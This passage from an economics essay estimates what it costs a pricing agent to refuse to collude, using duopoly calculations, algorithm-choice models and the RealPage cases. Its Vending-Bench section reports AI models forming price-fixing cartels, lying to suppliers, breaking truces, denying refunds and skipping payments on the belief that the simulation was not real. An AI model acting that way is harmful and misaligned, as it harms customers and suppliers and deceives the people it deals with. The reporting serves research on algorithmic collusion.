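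Even then, it shows only that refusing would do little good. The extra profit still comes from suppressing competition, and on Heath's reasoning a firm doesn't become more entitled to that profit just because someone else would have taken it.

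## What refusing to coordinate costs or earns

A landlord's decision to replace an agent that refuses to coordinate depends largely on how the refusal affects her profit. We can calculate that effect in the test market, the duopoly with a competitive price of $1.473 and a monopoly price of $1.925, and it depends mostly on how the rival responds.

### One period of undercutting

Suppose both firms charge $1.925 and earn 33.75 per period. One of them then switches to an agent that refuses to coordinate and charges $1.473 at once, while the rival stays where it is. In the demand formula, the refusing firm's product now has a weight of $e^{(2-1.473)/0.25} \approx 8.23$. The rival's product has a weight of $e^{(2-1.925)/0.25} \approx 1.35$, and buying nothing has a weight of 1. Out of a hundred customers, the refusing firm therefore gets

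$$100 \cdot \frac{8.23}{8.23 + 1.35 + 1} \approx 77.8$$

At a margin of 47.3 cents each, it earns 36.8. The rival keeps 12.8 customers at 92.5 cents each and earns 11.8.

An agent that refuses to coordinate can charge more than that. If its rival charges $1.925, its most profitable price is about $1.66, at which it sells 62.4 units and earns 41.2.

| Refusing firm's price | Rival's price | Refusing firm earns | Rival earns |
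|---|---|---|---|
| $1.925 (it coordinates after all) | $1.925 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| $1.473 | $1.925 | 36.8 | 11.8 |
| $1.66 | $1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |
| $1.473 | $1.473 | 22.30 | 22.30 |

If $1.473 and $1.925 were the only possible prices, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out for pricing games in general. Each firm would earn more at the low price whatever the other charged, but both would earn more if they both charged the high price than if they both charged the low one.

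Refusing to coordinate pays as long as the rival does not respond. Once the rival also charges its best price each period, both firms end up charging $1.473 and earn 22.30, about 34% less than they earned by coordinating.

### How the rival's response changes the sum

If the rival answers a price cut with the competitive price forever, as in the grim trigger example, coordinating is worth more to any firm whose discount factor δ is above about 0.39. An agent that goes straight to $1.473 gains only about 3 in the first period, so for it the same calculation gives a lower threshold:

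$$\frac{36.8 - 33.75}{36.8 - 22.30} \approx 0.21$$

Almost any real firm is more patient than that. If a landlord changes rents monthly and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, her discount factor is about 0.99 per month. If her rival takes *k* months to respond, she earns 41.2 in each of those months, but coordinating is still worth more unless $\delta^k$ falls below 0.39. At her discount factor, the rival would have to take almost nine years to respond.

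Permanent retaliation, however, is an extreme case from textbooks. Suppose the rival instead answers each undercut with one period at the competitive price and then returns to $1.925. The refusing agent then undercuts it again, so its profit alternates between 41.2 and 22.30 and averages 31.7, only 6% less than it would earn by coordinating. If the rival's punishment lasts four periods, the average falls to 26.1 and the loss rises to 23%. The loss from refusing therefore depends on how long rivals punish undercutting, which an owner is unlikely to know in advance.

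Refusing can also cost money in a market that is competitive today. A profit-seeking agent could raise its price to $1.925 for one period to see whether its rival follows. If the rival stays at $1.473, the firm's profit for that period falls from 22.30 to 11.8, a loss of 10.5. If the rival follows in the next period and both keep the higher price, the firm gains an extra 11.45 in every later period, which is worth about 218 today at a discount factor of 0.95. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if it has at least a 5% chance of success. An agent that refuses to coordinate never makes the attempt, and its accounts would not show the forgone profit.

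Refusing to coordinate also has limited upside. An agent that cares only about profit will undercut a rival too, once it notices that the rival never responds to price cuts. A refusing agent can therefore earn more than an agent that coordinates out of habit or excessive caution, but never more than one that always finds the most profitable policy. The language models that Tran and Yu trained against a tit-for-tat rival are an example of excessive caution, because they did not respond to a price cut.

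### Beating the rival and earning less

The refusing firm earns at least as much as its rival in all of these examples. It earns 41.2 against 20.0 if the rival does nothing, averages 31.7 against 21.1 if the rival punishes it every other period, and ties at 22.30 if the rival gives up coordinating. But in the last two cases it would have earned more by coordinating. Refusal therefore looks good almost everywhere when judged by profit relative to the rival's, but only against rivals that don't respond when judged by absolute profit.

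An agent's profit relative to its rival's can be higher at a price too low to maximise its own profit. Against a rival at $1.925, an agent that charges $1.473 earns 25 more than the rival. If it charges $1.66 instead, its own profit rises by 4.4, but its lead falls to 21.

Absolute profit is the right measure for an owner choosing an agent for her own building, because she pays her bills from it. Relative profit matters when firms copy whoever does best nearby. Suppose there are fifty towns with two landlords each, and every rival that can coordinate also retaliates permanently. In a town with one refusing agent, both landlords soon earn 22.30, so neither has a reason to copy the other's software. But a supplier with figures from all fifty towns would see that landlords earn 33.75 each where both agents coordinate and 22.30 elsewhere, so refusal looks worse in the wider comparison.

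Absolute profit also determines who can stay in business. The figures so far leave out fixed costs, such as insurance and salaries. If these come to 15 per period, a firm can survive on the competitive profit of 22.30, but a firm that tries to keep prices high by staying at $1.925 while its rival charges $1.473 earns only 11.8 and eventually fails. If fixed costs come to 25, neither firm can survive at the competitive price, and the firm that refuses to coordinate may be the one that closes.

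A rival that is losing money is also unlikely to leave its pricing unchanged. In *Adversarial competition and collusion in algorithmic markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) modelled a firm that learns how its competitors' pricing algorithms respond and then exploits them. The firm could raise its own profit at its competitors' expense, but the researchers expected competitors whose profits collapsed to change their algorithms or switch them off. The researchers found that the firm could instead steer the market to prices that raised everyone's profit, which gave competitors no reason to intervene.

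This weakens the case for refusal as a way to make money. A firm that understands its rival's software well enough to exploit it can also use that knowledge to coordinate, which lasts longer than exploitation. A refusing agent would have to give up that option. It can still limit how much it provokes the rival by charging $1.66, its best reply, which cuts the rival's profit by 41%, rather than $1.473, which cuts it by 65%.

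In German markets with two petrol stations, margins did not change when only one station had the software, which also suggests that real competitors don't keep their prices high regardless of what a rival does.

### Four language models that share a market

In the examples above, one firm holds its price while the other undercuts it. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found a similar division between language models, none of which had been told to refuse anything. Lee extended the test market to four sellers, which lowers the competitive price to $1.33 and raises the monopoly price to $2.05. With a hundred customers, each seller earns 8.15 at the competitive price and 20.1 at the monopoly price.

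Undercutting is more tempting in this market. A seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the other three stay at $2.05 earns 34, and each of the others drops to about 8. With four sellers and the best possible undercut of about $1.60, the patience threshold is 0.56 instead of 0.39. Most firms are still patient enough to prefer coordination if all three rivals would retaliate permanently.

Lee used four cheap models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each had its reasoning set as low as possible. The prompt was a shortened version of P1, the prompt that had produced the highest prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and one had all four. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods and measured profits over the last 50 periods.

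DeepSeek was the most likely to undercut. In the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut it, it lowered its price in the next period 63% of the time. Its results are the closest in this experiment to what a refusing agent might earn, although it sometimes settled on high prices too. The table converts Lee's profit gains into profit per firm.

| Market | DeepSeek firms earn | Other firms earn |
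|---|---|---|
| Four DeepSeek | 11.0 | |
| Two DeepSeek, two Gemini | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| Two DeepSeek, two Claude | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| Four Gemini | | 16.8 |
| Four Claude | | 17.6 |

The DeepSeek firms earned more than their rivals in both mixed markets, but switching to DeepSeek from the rivals' model would have raised their earnings in only one case. If two firms in an all-Gemini market had switched to DeepSeek, their earnings would have risen from 16.8 to 18.6. If two firms in an all-Claude market had switched, their earnings would have fallen 27%, from 17.6 to 12.8, although they would still have earned more than the remaining Claude firms.

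The loss is better established than the gain. The 95% confidence interval for the all-Gemini market reaches 18.6, so chance could explain the improvement there. Lee also changed two firms at a time, so the results don't show what one firm would have gained by switching alone.

How the models adjusted their prices may explain the difference. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50, both above the monopoly price, and both then came down. After about 30 periods, they nearly stopped responding to rivals' prices. When a rival had just undercut them, Gemini firms lowered their prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude firms only 18%. In the Gemini market, prices were still high when Gemini nearly stopped responding. The Gemini firms averaged $1.85, and the DeepSeek firms stayed six cents below them and kept the extra customers for the remaining 150 or so periods. In the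 Claude market, DeepSeek had already pulled prices down by then, and the averages were $1.59 and $1.53.

Undercutting seems to have been profitable when it came late, after rivals had stopped responding to price changes, while early undercutting lowered everyone's prices. An agent that refuses to coordinate can't time its price cuts this way, because it would be helping to keep prices high while it waited for rivals to settle there.

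An agent that doesn't coordinate can do badly, as GPT-5 nano did. In markets of its own copies, its prices usually drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20 and never settled. When two GPT firms shared a market with two DeepSeek firms, the GPT firms earned about 2.4 per period, less than a third of the competitive profit, while the DeepSeek firms earned 11.3. According to Lee, GPT's price tended to be above its partner's just after the partner had cut its price, and below it just after the partner had raised it. GPT's low profit came from this poor timing, so it doesn't show how much an agent would lose by refusing to coordinate on principle.

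Lee ranks the models by profit, with DeepSeek first, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. That order held in the two-by-two markets, but in the market with one of each model, Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek. Prices there averaged $1.41, close to the competitive level, so there was little extra profit to divide. Lee expects the ranking to change as companies replace their models. The experiment used only one prompt, and more capable models might learn to respond to a rival that keeps its price a few cents below theirs.

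### Vending machines with a bank balance

The agents in Lee's market could only set prices. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, language models run a whole business. Each model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* adds that some suppliers are adversarial. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

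In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, according to TechFeed. They know their competitors are AI systems but see only human names. Models can fix prices in this version but not in the solo one, which has no competitors, so the solo balance roughly measures business skill apart from collusion.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, averaged just over $8,000 in its solo runs, according to Futurism. In the arena, it competed against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5, according to Inc., and Claude World reports that it recruited all three into a price-fixing cartel. It also lied to suppliers, getting a 40% discount from one by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from it alone.

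Its successors behaved quite differently from one another:

| Model | Solo balance | Cartels in the arena | Arena result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Joined some, but fewer than earlier models | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7's | Started every cartel in five games | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined them in all six games | About $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 |
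| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times and never joined | $8,094, behind GPT-6 Sol with $10,530 |

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception of earlier Claude models and fixed prices less, but also earned much less. Refusing to collude can't fully explain the lower earnings, because the model also earned less in solo runs, where it had no competitors to collude with.

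Opus 4.8 was also much easier to defraud. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. Anthropic also found it somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent tests, including tests of resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads.

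Some of the loss may still come from honesty. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and earlier Claude models had used invented quotes to get discounts. But that loss would come from refusing to lie to suppliers, and an agent could refuse to coordinate prices and still negotiate ruthlessly.

Opus 4.8's arena prices are even stronger evidence against scruples as the explanation. Andon Labs says arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option, which makes undercutting even more rewarding than in the test market. An agent that refused to coordinate would have cut its price, but Opus 4.8 charged far more than its competitors for a Coke and kept the price up after sales had stopped, because it had decided on "premium positioning".

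Opus 4.8 was also inconsistent about refusing. In one game it agreed to a cartel, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and threatened competitors with a price war if they charged less. When it declined to collude, it seemed worried about being caught. It dismissed one scheme as "risky and probably against the rules". An agent with that motive might join a cartel it thought nobody would discover.

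Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing, and it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals. GPT-5.5 accepted none and finished ahead of Fable 5.

In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

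Claude Opus 5 looks more like an opportunist than a loyal cartel member. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In the test market, breaking truces would earn more than honestly refusing them, as long as rivals still believe the agent's promises. An agent that persuades its rival to charge $1.925 and then undercuts it earns 41.2, whereas one that refuses the deal may face a rival charging $1.473 and earn 22.30.

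Even so, Opus 5 finished about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a lower solo balance and paid customers $655 in refunds, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't refuse to coordinate either, since it broke two truces that it must have made first. But its result counts against the idea that the most aggressive cartel-builder will finish with the most money.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the closest to a refusing agent in these tests. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers about what others charged and refused customers refunds. It is a cleaner test of refusing to collude than Opus 4.8 because it dropped the cartels but kept the other dishonest practices.

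Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5 in the solo runs. Refusing to join cartels can't explain the gap, because those runs had no competitors. The gap is also smaller than the leaderboard's margin of error for Opus 5's average, which is about $2,100. In the arena, Opus 5.5 had a higher balance than Opus 5 had reached in its own games, but it faced different competitors. Neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded in Opus 5.5's arena games, so Opus 5.5 never had to compete with a cartel or decide whether to undercut one.

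GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without colluding. It had earned $14,428 on its own, far more than the other two, so its skill is enough to explain the result. It also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for, which may have helped.

### Why the arena can't give the price of refusal

Andon Labs ranks models by their final balances, so its rankings measure relative profit. A successful cartel makes all its members richer, including the ones that finish last. Fable 5 might have earned more with its cartels than without them and still have lost to Opus 4.8, which also took part in them. Measuring the cost of refusing would require running the same models against the same competitors twice, allowing collusion in only one run, and comparing each model's balance between the two runs.

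The arena comparisons also rest on only four to six games each, and the competitors differ for each new model. In a game with several models, one that collapses can also change the others' sales. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports an early win for GPT-5.5, which used "clean tactics" against a model that lied to suppliers. That win fits the later results, but the outlet's source was a post by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes GPT-5.5.

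The models may not have behaved as they would in a real business. Their instructions were to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, which a model might treat as permission to act ruthlessly. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned in one case that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. A model that thinks nobody will get hurt has less reason to refuse a cartel. But Opus 4.8 also wondered what penalties the simulation's designers had built in, and expecting a penalty would give a model more reason to refuse.

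## How pricing software is bought and what the purchase rewards

A landlord choosing a pricing agent cannot see how it would interact with her competitors' software. She has to rely on the supplier's promises, perhaps a trial in one of her buildings, and later her own revenue figures. If agents that coordinate look better on this evidence, a supplier whose agent refuses to coordinate may go out of business, even though most landlords would rather not harm their tenants.

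### Whether owners can afford scruples

Competition can spread conduct that most owners dislike. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, gives the example of child labour. If children cost less to employ than adults, a factory that hires them can cut its prices. Its competitors then earn less, and some start hiring children too. Shleifer assumes that owners value ethical conduct but treat it as a normal good, meaning that they will give up more profit for it when they are richer. When less scrupulous rivals push prices down, an owner's income falls and she becomes less willing to give up profit to act ethically.

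Shleifer's argument depends on misconduct lowering prices, but collusion raises them. While a rival keeps its price high, the owner of an agent that refuses to collude gets richer. Shleifer assumes that people will pay more for ethical behavior as they get richer, so the owner should become more willing to pay for it.

Shleifer's argument fits the suppliers better. They compete for landlords, and if landlords earn more with agents that coordinate, a supplier that refuses to build one has to charge less. The landlords won't object to coordination either. Shleifer points out that when a bribe lowers a firm's taxes, both the firm and the official gain, so neither reports it. A landlord and her software supplier are in a similar position, because the tenants bear the cost.

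Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the idea that stronger competition makes suppliers less ethical. Suppose landlords would pay $10 a month less for an agent that refuses to coordinate, and the supplier would give up $12 a month per customer to spare the tenants. The supplier can cut its fee by $10, keep all its customers and still prefer this to selling an agent that coordinates. If more competitors arrive, fees fall, but the $10 and $12 stay the same, and so does the supplier's choice. Stronger competition makes it easier to lose a customer by refusing to coordinate, but thinner margins also make each customer less valuable, and in their model the two effects cancel out.

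The result holds only if the supplier can change its price freely and cares about harm in proportion to how much it sells. It also fails when margins are too thin. If competition leaves the supplier only $8 a month above cost, it loses money on every customer after a $10 price cut, and it must copy its less scrupulous competitors or close. Shleifer similarly expects moral persuasion to work best on firms with profits to spare. So whether a conscientious supplier survives depends on how much landlords lose by refusing to coordinate, compared with the margin on the software.

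### What a trial in one building can show

Landlords who used RealPage's advisory service agreed to judge its software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. RealPage tracked how often landlords followed its recommendations, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company also pressed them to end concessions such as a free month's rent.

A high acceptance rate shows that managers follow the software's recommendations, not that following them earns money. Revenue growth is closer to what a landlord cares about, but better forecasting and coordination with rivals can both raise it. A landlord whose revenue rises by 5% cannot tell from that figure how much of the increase came from each, so she may pay for coordination without knowing it.

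A trial in one building can measure the forecasting gain fairly well, but it is much worse at measuring what coordination adds, because that depends on how and when rivals respond. The table shows what a firm in the test market would see if it tried a new agent.

| Trial | Profit before | Until the rival responds | After the rival responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusing agent, where both firms had charged $1.925 | 33.75 | 41.2 | 22.30 |
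| An agent that raises its price to $1.925, where both had charged $1.473 | 22.30 | 11.8 | 33.75 |

The last column assumes that the rival prices competitively after the refusing agent cuts its price, and raises its own price after the other agent does. A trial that ends before the rival responds shows a 22% gain from refusing to coordinate, which later becomes a 34% loss, and a 47% loss from trying to coordinate, which later becomes a 51% gain.

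People in the rental business seem to have understood this. The *Class Action Complaint* (2022) that the law firm Lieff Cabraser filed against RealPage on behalf of renters cites an industry executive's view that landlords as a group would do better by limiting their discounts. But according to the same executive, a landlord who lowered rents while the others didn't would outperform them. A short trial would therefore reward the landlord who lowered rents.

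A landlord who compares the trial building with her rivals' buildings will not see a gain from coordination, because coordination raises everyone's profit together. Coordination alone therefore cannot fulfil a supplier's promise to beat the market. The Kentucky Attorney General quotes a different promise from RealPage, that a "rising tide raises all ships". Landlords can check that promise only by comparing their revenue with an earlier year's or another city's, and demand may have changed for reasons unrelated to the software.

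A landlord could test whether the software's gains come from better forecasting or from coordination by trying it in several buildings. Better forecasting should help even in a building with no close competitor, while coordination should help only where there are rivals to coordinate with. The German petrol stations are roughly a large version of this test, and margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. But a landlord who finds that most of her gain comes from buildings with rivals may simply conclude that the software works best there.

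### Choosing an algorithm when rivals choose too

So far, only one firm has been choosing a new agent, while its rival's software stayed the same. In an algorithm-choice game, both firms choose their algorithms first, and the algorithms then compete. An algorithm survives only if its owner has no better option, given what the other firm has chosen.

Carissimo and colleagues built a game of this kind for Q-learning agents. Two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make. Each firm sets a whole-number price from 0 to 6, and the one with the lower price gets every customer. Customers buy 6 − *p* units, where *p* is the lower price. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 3, they share a profit of 9. If both charge 1, they share a profit of 5, and neither can gain by changing its price alone.

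Each designer chooses three settings: how fast the agent learns, how often it tries a random price, and how much weight it gives to future profit. Ten values for each setting give 1,000 possible agents and a million pairs. Carissimo and colleagues ran every pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds and scored each agent by its average profit over the whole run, including the rounds it spent learning.

Only one pair of settings leaves neither designer with a reason to change. In that pair, both agents have a learning rate of 0.12, charge a random price about 28% of the time, and value a dollar of profit next round at 22 cents. Their prices jump around and average only slightly above the competitive level.

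Grim trigger would need a discount factor of at least 0.64 in this market, so an agent at 0.22 gives future profit far too little weight for the threat of punishment to keep its price high. The designers care about average profit over all 40,000 rounds, yet they do best with an agent that largely ignores the future. In this game, self-interested designers would therefore choose an agent quite close to one that refuses to coordinate, and choosing one that refuses would reduce their profit very little.

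In the pairs that earned the most together, one agent learned fast, experimented a lot and gave future profits a lot of weight, while the other learned slowly, experimented little and gave future profits little weight. The second agent earned more, and the first agent's designer could do better with different settings. Carissimo and colleagues therefore argue that such pairs require joint tuning, which they call orchestration and regard as explicit collusion. They say the same of the stable high prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where both agents had identical settings and reduced their experimenting on the same schedule.

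That goes further than their results. An outcome that isn't an equilibrium of a game played once can still arise without an agreement if designers keep adjusting their software in response to each other. The scoring also makes experiments expensive. A firm that trained its agent in a simulation first would avoid that expense and might choose quite different settings.

Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, let firms keep revising their algorithms and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, an algorithm is a rule that sets a firm's price for each price its rival might charge. The algorithms react to each other almost instantly, but each firm can replace its own only occasionally, at random times. Before doing so, it can try a few prices to see how the rival's algorithm responds.

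The simplest version has only two prices, such as $1.473 and $1.925 in the test market. Suppose firm A's algorithm always charges $1.473. Firm B could do the same, but it does better with tit-for-tat, which copies A's price. B loses no profit at first, since both firms charge $1.473 either way. When A's owner can next change her algorithm, she finds that B will match whatever she charges. Both firms earn more at the monopoly price of $1.925, so she raises her price to that level. Once both firms use tit-for-tat, the monopoly price lasts.

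For standard forms of demand, including the kind in the test market, Lamba and Zhuk prove that the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome when the firms choose between two prices, even without an agreement. With more prices to choose from, both firms still earn more than under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or above it.

Several assumptions separate the two models:

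| | Carissimo and colleagues | Lamba and Zhuk |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner chooses | How her agent learns | Exactly how it responds to each price |
| Cost of learning about the rival | Counts in full | Too small to matter |
| Changing the algorithm later | Not possible | Possible at random times |
| What she knows about the rival's algorithm | Its settings, in equilibrium | Its response to every price |

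The last two rows probably matter most. Tit-for-tat pays off for firm B only because A's owner will later examine it and switch. The rule must also stay in place long enough for her to rely on it, which is why Lamba and Zhuk stress that software commits a firm to its prices in a way that a manager's intentions don't. Their result weakens when firms can use more complicated strategies that depend on the whole history, and both collusion and conflict can then last.

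In Lamba and Zhuk's two-price market, an owner who always installs the fixed competitive price of $1.473 on principle gives up 11.45 per period, or 34% of the 33.75 she would earn under full coordination, and her rival's tit-for-tat software makes the loss easy to see. A less rigid refusing agent could always charge whatever earns the most this period against the rival's current price. If the rival's owner knows this, the rival does best by fixing its own price at about $1.63, because the refusing agent then charges about $1.54. The rival earns 23.7, slightly more than under competition, and the refusing firm earns about 29, which is 14% less than under full coordination. The refusing agent has neither promised nor punished anything, but customers still pay more than the competitive price, though far less than the $1.925 they would pay under full coordination.

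The evidence from German petrol stations does not settle which model is closer to reality. Margins rose when both stations in a market had pricing software, contrary to what Carissimo and colleagues would expect of independent designers. But the rise took a couple of years, much longer than we would expect if owners could read each other's algorithms at almost no cost. A third possibility is that both stations bought from the same supplier. In that case one company tuned both algorithms, and we would need to know what it would gain by making them coordinate.

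### What a supplier gains from coordination

RealPage, Yardi and other companies sell the same pricing software to firms that compete with each other. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, find that such a supplier would not raise all its customers' prices to increase their profits and charge them a higher fee, provided it has no agreement with them and wants only to maximise its licence fees. They disclose that Harrington had previously worked for a defendant in private litigation over a company of this kind, and state that nobody connected with the litigation funded or reviewed the study.

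In their model, the software's real advantage is that it can see how strong demand is in each part of the market. Firms without it have to charge the same price everywhere. The following example puts numbers into their formulas. Each unit costs $30 to make, and a firm sells

$$q = a - p + \tfrac{1}{2}P$$

units, where *p* is its own price, *P* is the average price of its many rivals, and *a* is 100, 120 or 140, depending on whether demand is weak, average or strong. Each is equally likely, and every firm uses the software.

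| Demand | Price if each firm designed its own software | Price with the supplier's software | Price a cartel would charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $87 | $80 | $115 |
| Average | $100 | $100 | $135 |
| Strong | $113 | $120 | $155 |

The supplier's prices average $100, the same as if the firms had designed the software separately. But they rise and fall with demand as steeply as a cartel's would. The supplier takes into account that when demand is strong, each customer can charge more because the others do too.

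To see why the software adds no general markup, suppose it set every price $10 higher. Ignoring the gain from tracking demand, a firm using the software would earn 5,200 instead of 4,900. A firm without it could undercut the users at $102.50 and earn about 5,256, so the markup helps the non-user more than the users. The fee a customer will accept depends on how much more it earns with the software than without it. Including the gain from tracking demand, the markup reduces that difference from about 133 to 77.

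This differs from the idea that suppliers sell coordination. A landlord would like her rivals to use coordinating software, but has less reason to buy it herself if she can benefit from their high rents anyway. In the model, each firm is too small for its own decision to affect the market, so the model fits a city with hundreds of landlords better than a street with two.

A steeper price schedule doesn't have this problem, because a firm without the software cannot see which parts of the market have strong demand and so cannot undercut selectively. But a firm with the software could earn more by charging $115 where demand is strong and its rivals charge $120, and $85 where demand is weak and they charge $80. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the supplier therefore threatens to cut off any customer that departs from the recommended prices. If firms value a dollar next period at 90 cents, the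 threat is effective enough that the strong-demand price falls by less than a dollar.

Without such a threat, buyers may undo the coordination themselves. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people representing firms could hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm that was able to collude. They used it more when they could override its prices. Prices were lower than when people set all the prices themselves, whether participants could override the algorithm or had to commit in advance. This was a laboratory game, but it suggests that buyers want control, and that a supplier selling coordination has to persuade them not to override the algorithm.

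In the same example, a supplier that refused to coordinate its customers' prices could charge a fee of about 119 instead of 133, or 11% less. Its software would price as each firm would have priced alone, at $87, $100 and $113. Customers would be no worse off, because the fee takes their whole gain in either case. The supplier would also not need to threaten them, since none could do better by departing from the recommendations. It could probably survive on the lower fee unless competition had already cut its margin to almost nothing.

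*The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) studied an earlier version of the model with two firms and found that the firms' customers lose overall when prices respond more steeply to demand, even though the average price stays the same. The loss is larger when the products are more alike, because competition would otherwise have kept prices close to cost.

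The same example shows that a trial can mislead. If a single firm adopts the supplier's $80, $100 and $120 prices while all its rivals charge $100, it earns 4,900 on average, the same as before. Once every firm uses the software, each earns 5,033 before the fee. The first buyer sees no benefit from software that all of them would pay for later, so early trials would favour the less steep version, which happens to be the conscientious one.

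Harrington and Ortner's result depends heavily on how the supplier charges and on whether its customers have agreed to collude. Harrington notes in an earlier paper that a supplier paid a share of its customers' profits could act as a cartel manager, since it would gain from raising those profits. If the supplier acts on behalf of colluding firms, other models that Harrington and Ortner cite predict prices above the competitive level.

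The model also fits poorly with what the Justice Department alleged about RealPage. A supplier that only wanted licence fees would design software that cut rents sharply where demand was weak, but RealPage's software allegedly had guardrails that limited cuts. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month also suggests higher average rents, not just more variable ones. Either the landlords had some understanding with RealPage or each other, or the software served a purpose that the model leaves out, such as reassuring landlords who disliked seeing their rents fall.

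### What buyers tell their programmers

Many firms hire someone to write a pricing program instead of buying a finished product, and what they ask for can affect the prices the program sets. Ershov and Lyons (2025), in *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors*, tested this in a randomised trial on Upwork, a website where firms hire freelancers. They also collected pricing programs from a language model.

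The plan was to hire 300 beginner programmers for at most $50 each and give them a week. Each received a year of simulated daily data on one firm's prices, sales and costs, its competitor's prices, and some information about the market. The simulated firms priced almost competitively but made errors, so a good program could improve on their pricing.

One group got only the basic instructions. Another got a reminder that customers are less likely to buy expensive products and that the program should reflect this. The plan was to give a third group a warning that antitrust authorities may inspect pricing algorithms, along with an explanation of how algorithms can keep prices high by punishing price cuts.

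The reminder about customers helped the programmers write programs that set prices closer to competitive levels. In their summary of the results, Ershov and Lyons report no such benefit from the antitrust warning. This is perhaps unsurprising because the programs, including the language model's, were on average simpler than the Q-learning agents in the experiments, and a warning against punishing competitors would change little in a program that doesn't account for how competitors will react.

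Programs with the wrong model of demand posed the greatest risk of high prices. Demand is easy to model wrongly. If a shop charges more at weekends, when it is also busier, high prices and high sales appear together in its records. A beginner who doesn't account for the weekends may conclude that customers hardly mind paying more.

A modest error of this kind can raise prices noticeably without any coordination. If both firms in the test market underestimate by a sixth how strongly customers react to price, each adds a margin of 0.30/(1 − *s*) instead of 0.25/(1 − *s*). The price then settles at about $1.56 instead of $1.473, nearly a fifth of the way to the monopoly price.

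This mistake costs the owner money if her rivals price correctly, so she has an incentive to fix it. If her rivals make it too, both firms earn more than they would with accurate demand estimates, and neither has much reason to look for the error. An owner who wants competitive prices should therefore ask for a demand model she can check, rather than rely on a ban on collusion. This also suits the seller of a conscientious agent, because accurate demand estimation is easier to sell than a moral objection to collusion.

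### Software without rivals' private data

A supplier that kept its customers without using competitors' private data would be the clearest evidence that landlords would buy a more scrupulous product. LRO comes closest among the programs RealPage has owned. It relied mainly on rents that landlords typed in themselves, yet it was the main competitor to RealPage's own software before RealPage bought it. Evidently, a company could sell revenue software to large landlords without a nightly feed of rivals' private leases.

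However, those landlords were not necessarily choosing to refuse coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing among LRO users as well, so the product may have offered much the same benefit by other means. LRO also required more weekly work from its users, so it is hard to tell whether landlords who preferred YieldStar wanted the private data or just the convenience.

RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department requires the company to stop using competitors' current nonpublic data when it sets rents, so renewals will show whether landlords still pay for the software without that data. If most customers renew at similar fees, the forecasting alone was probably worth the price. But the restriction applies to all of RealPage's customers at once, so a landlord who renews knows that many of her rivals have lost the same data, whereas one who voluntarily buys an agent that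 refuses to coordinate has to expect her rivals to keep theirs.

RealPage says its customers have the option to remove competitors' nonpublic data. A landlord who used it before any court or regulator stepped in was choosing between two versions of the same product, with the same supplier and presumably the same support. The share of landlords who made that choice, and whether they later reversed it, would be better evidence of demand for software that refuses to coordinate than any trial in a single building.

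## Which kinds of algorithmic coordination the law punishes

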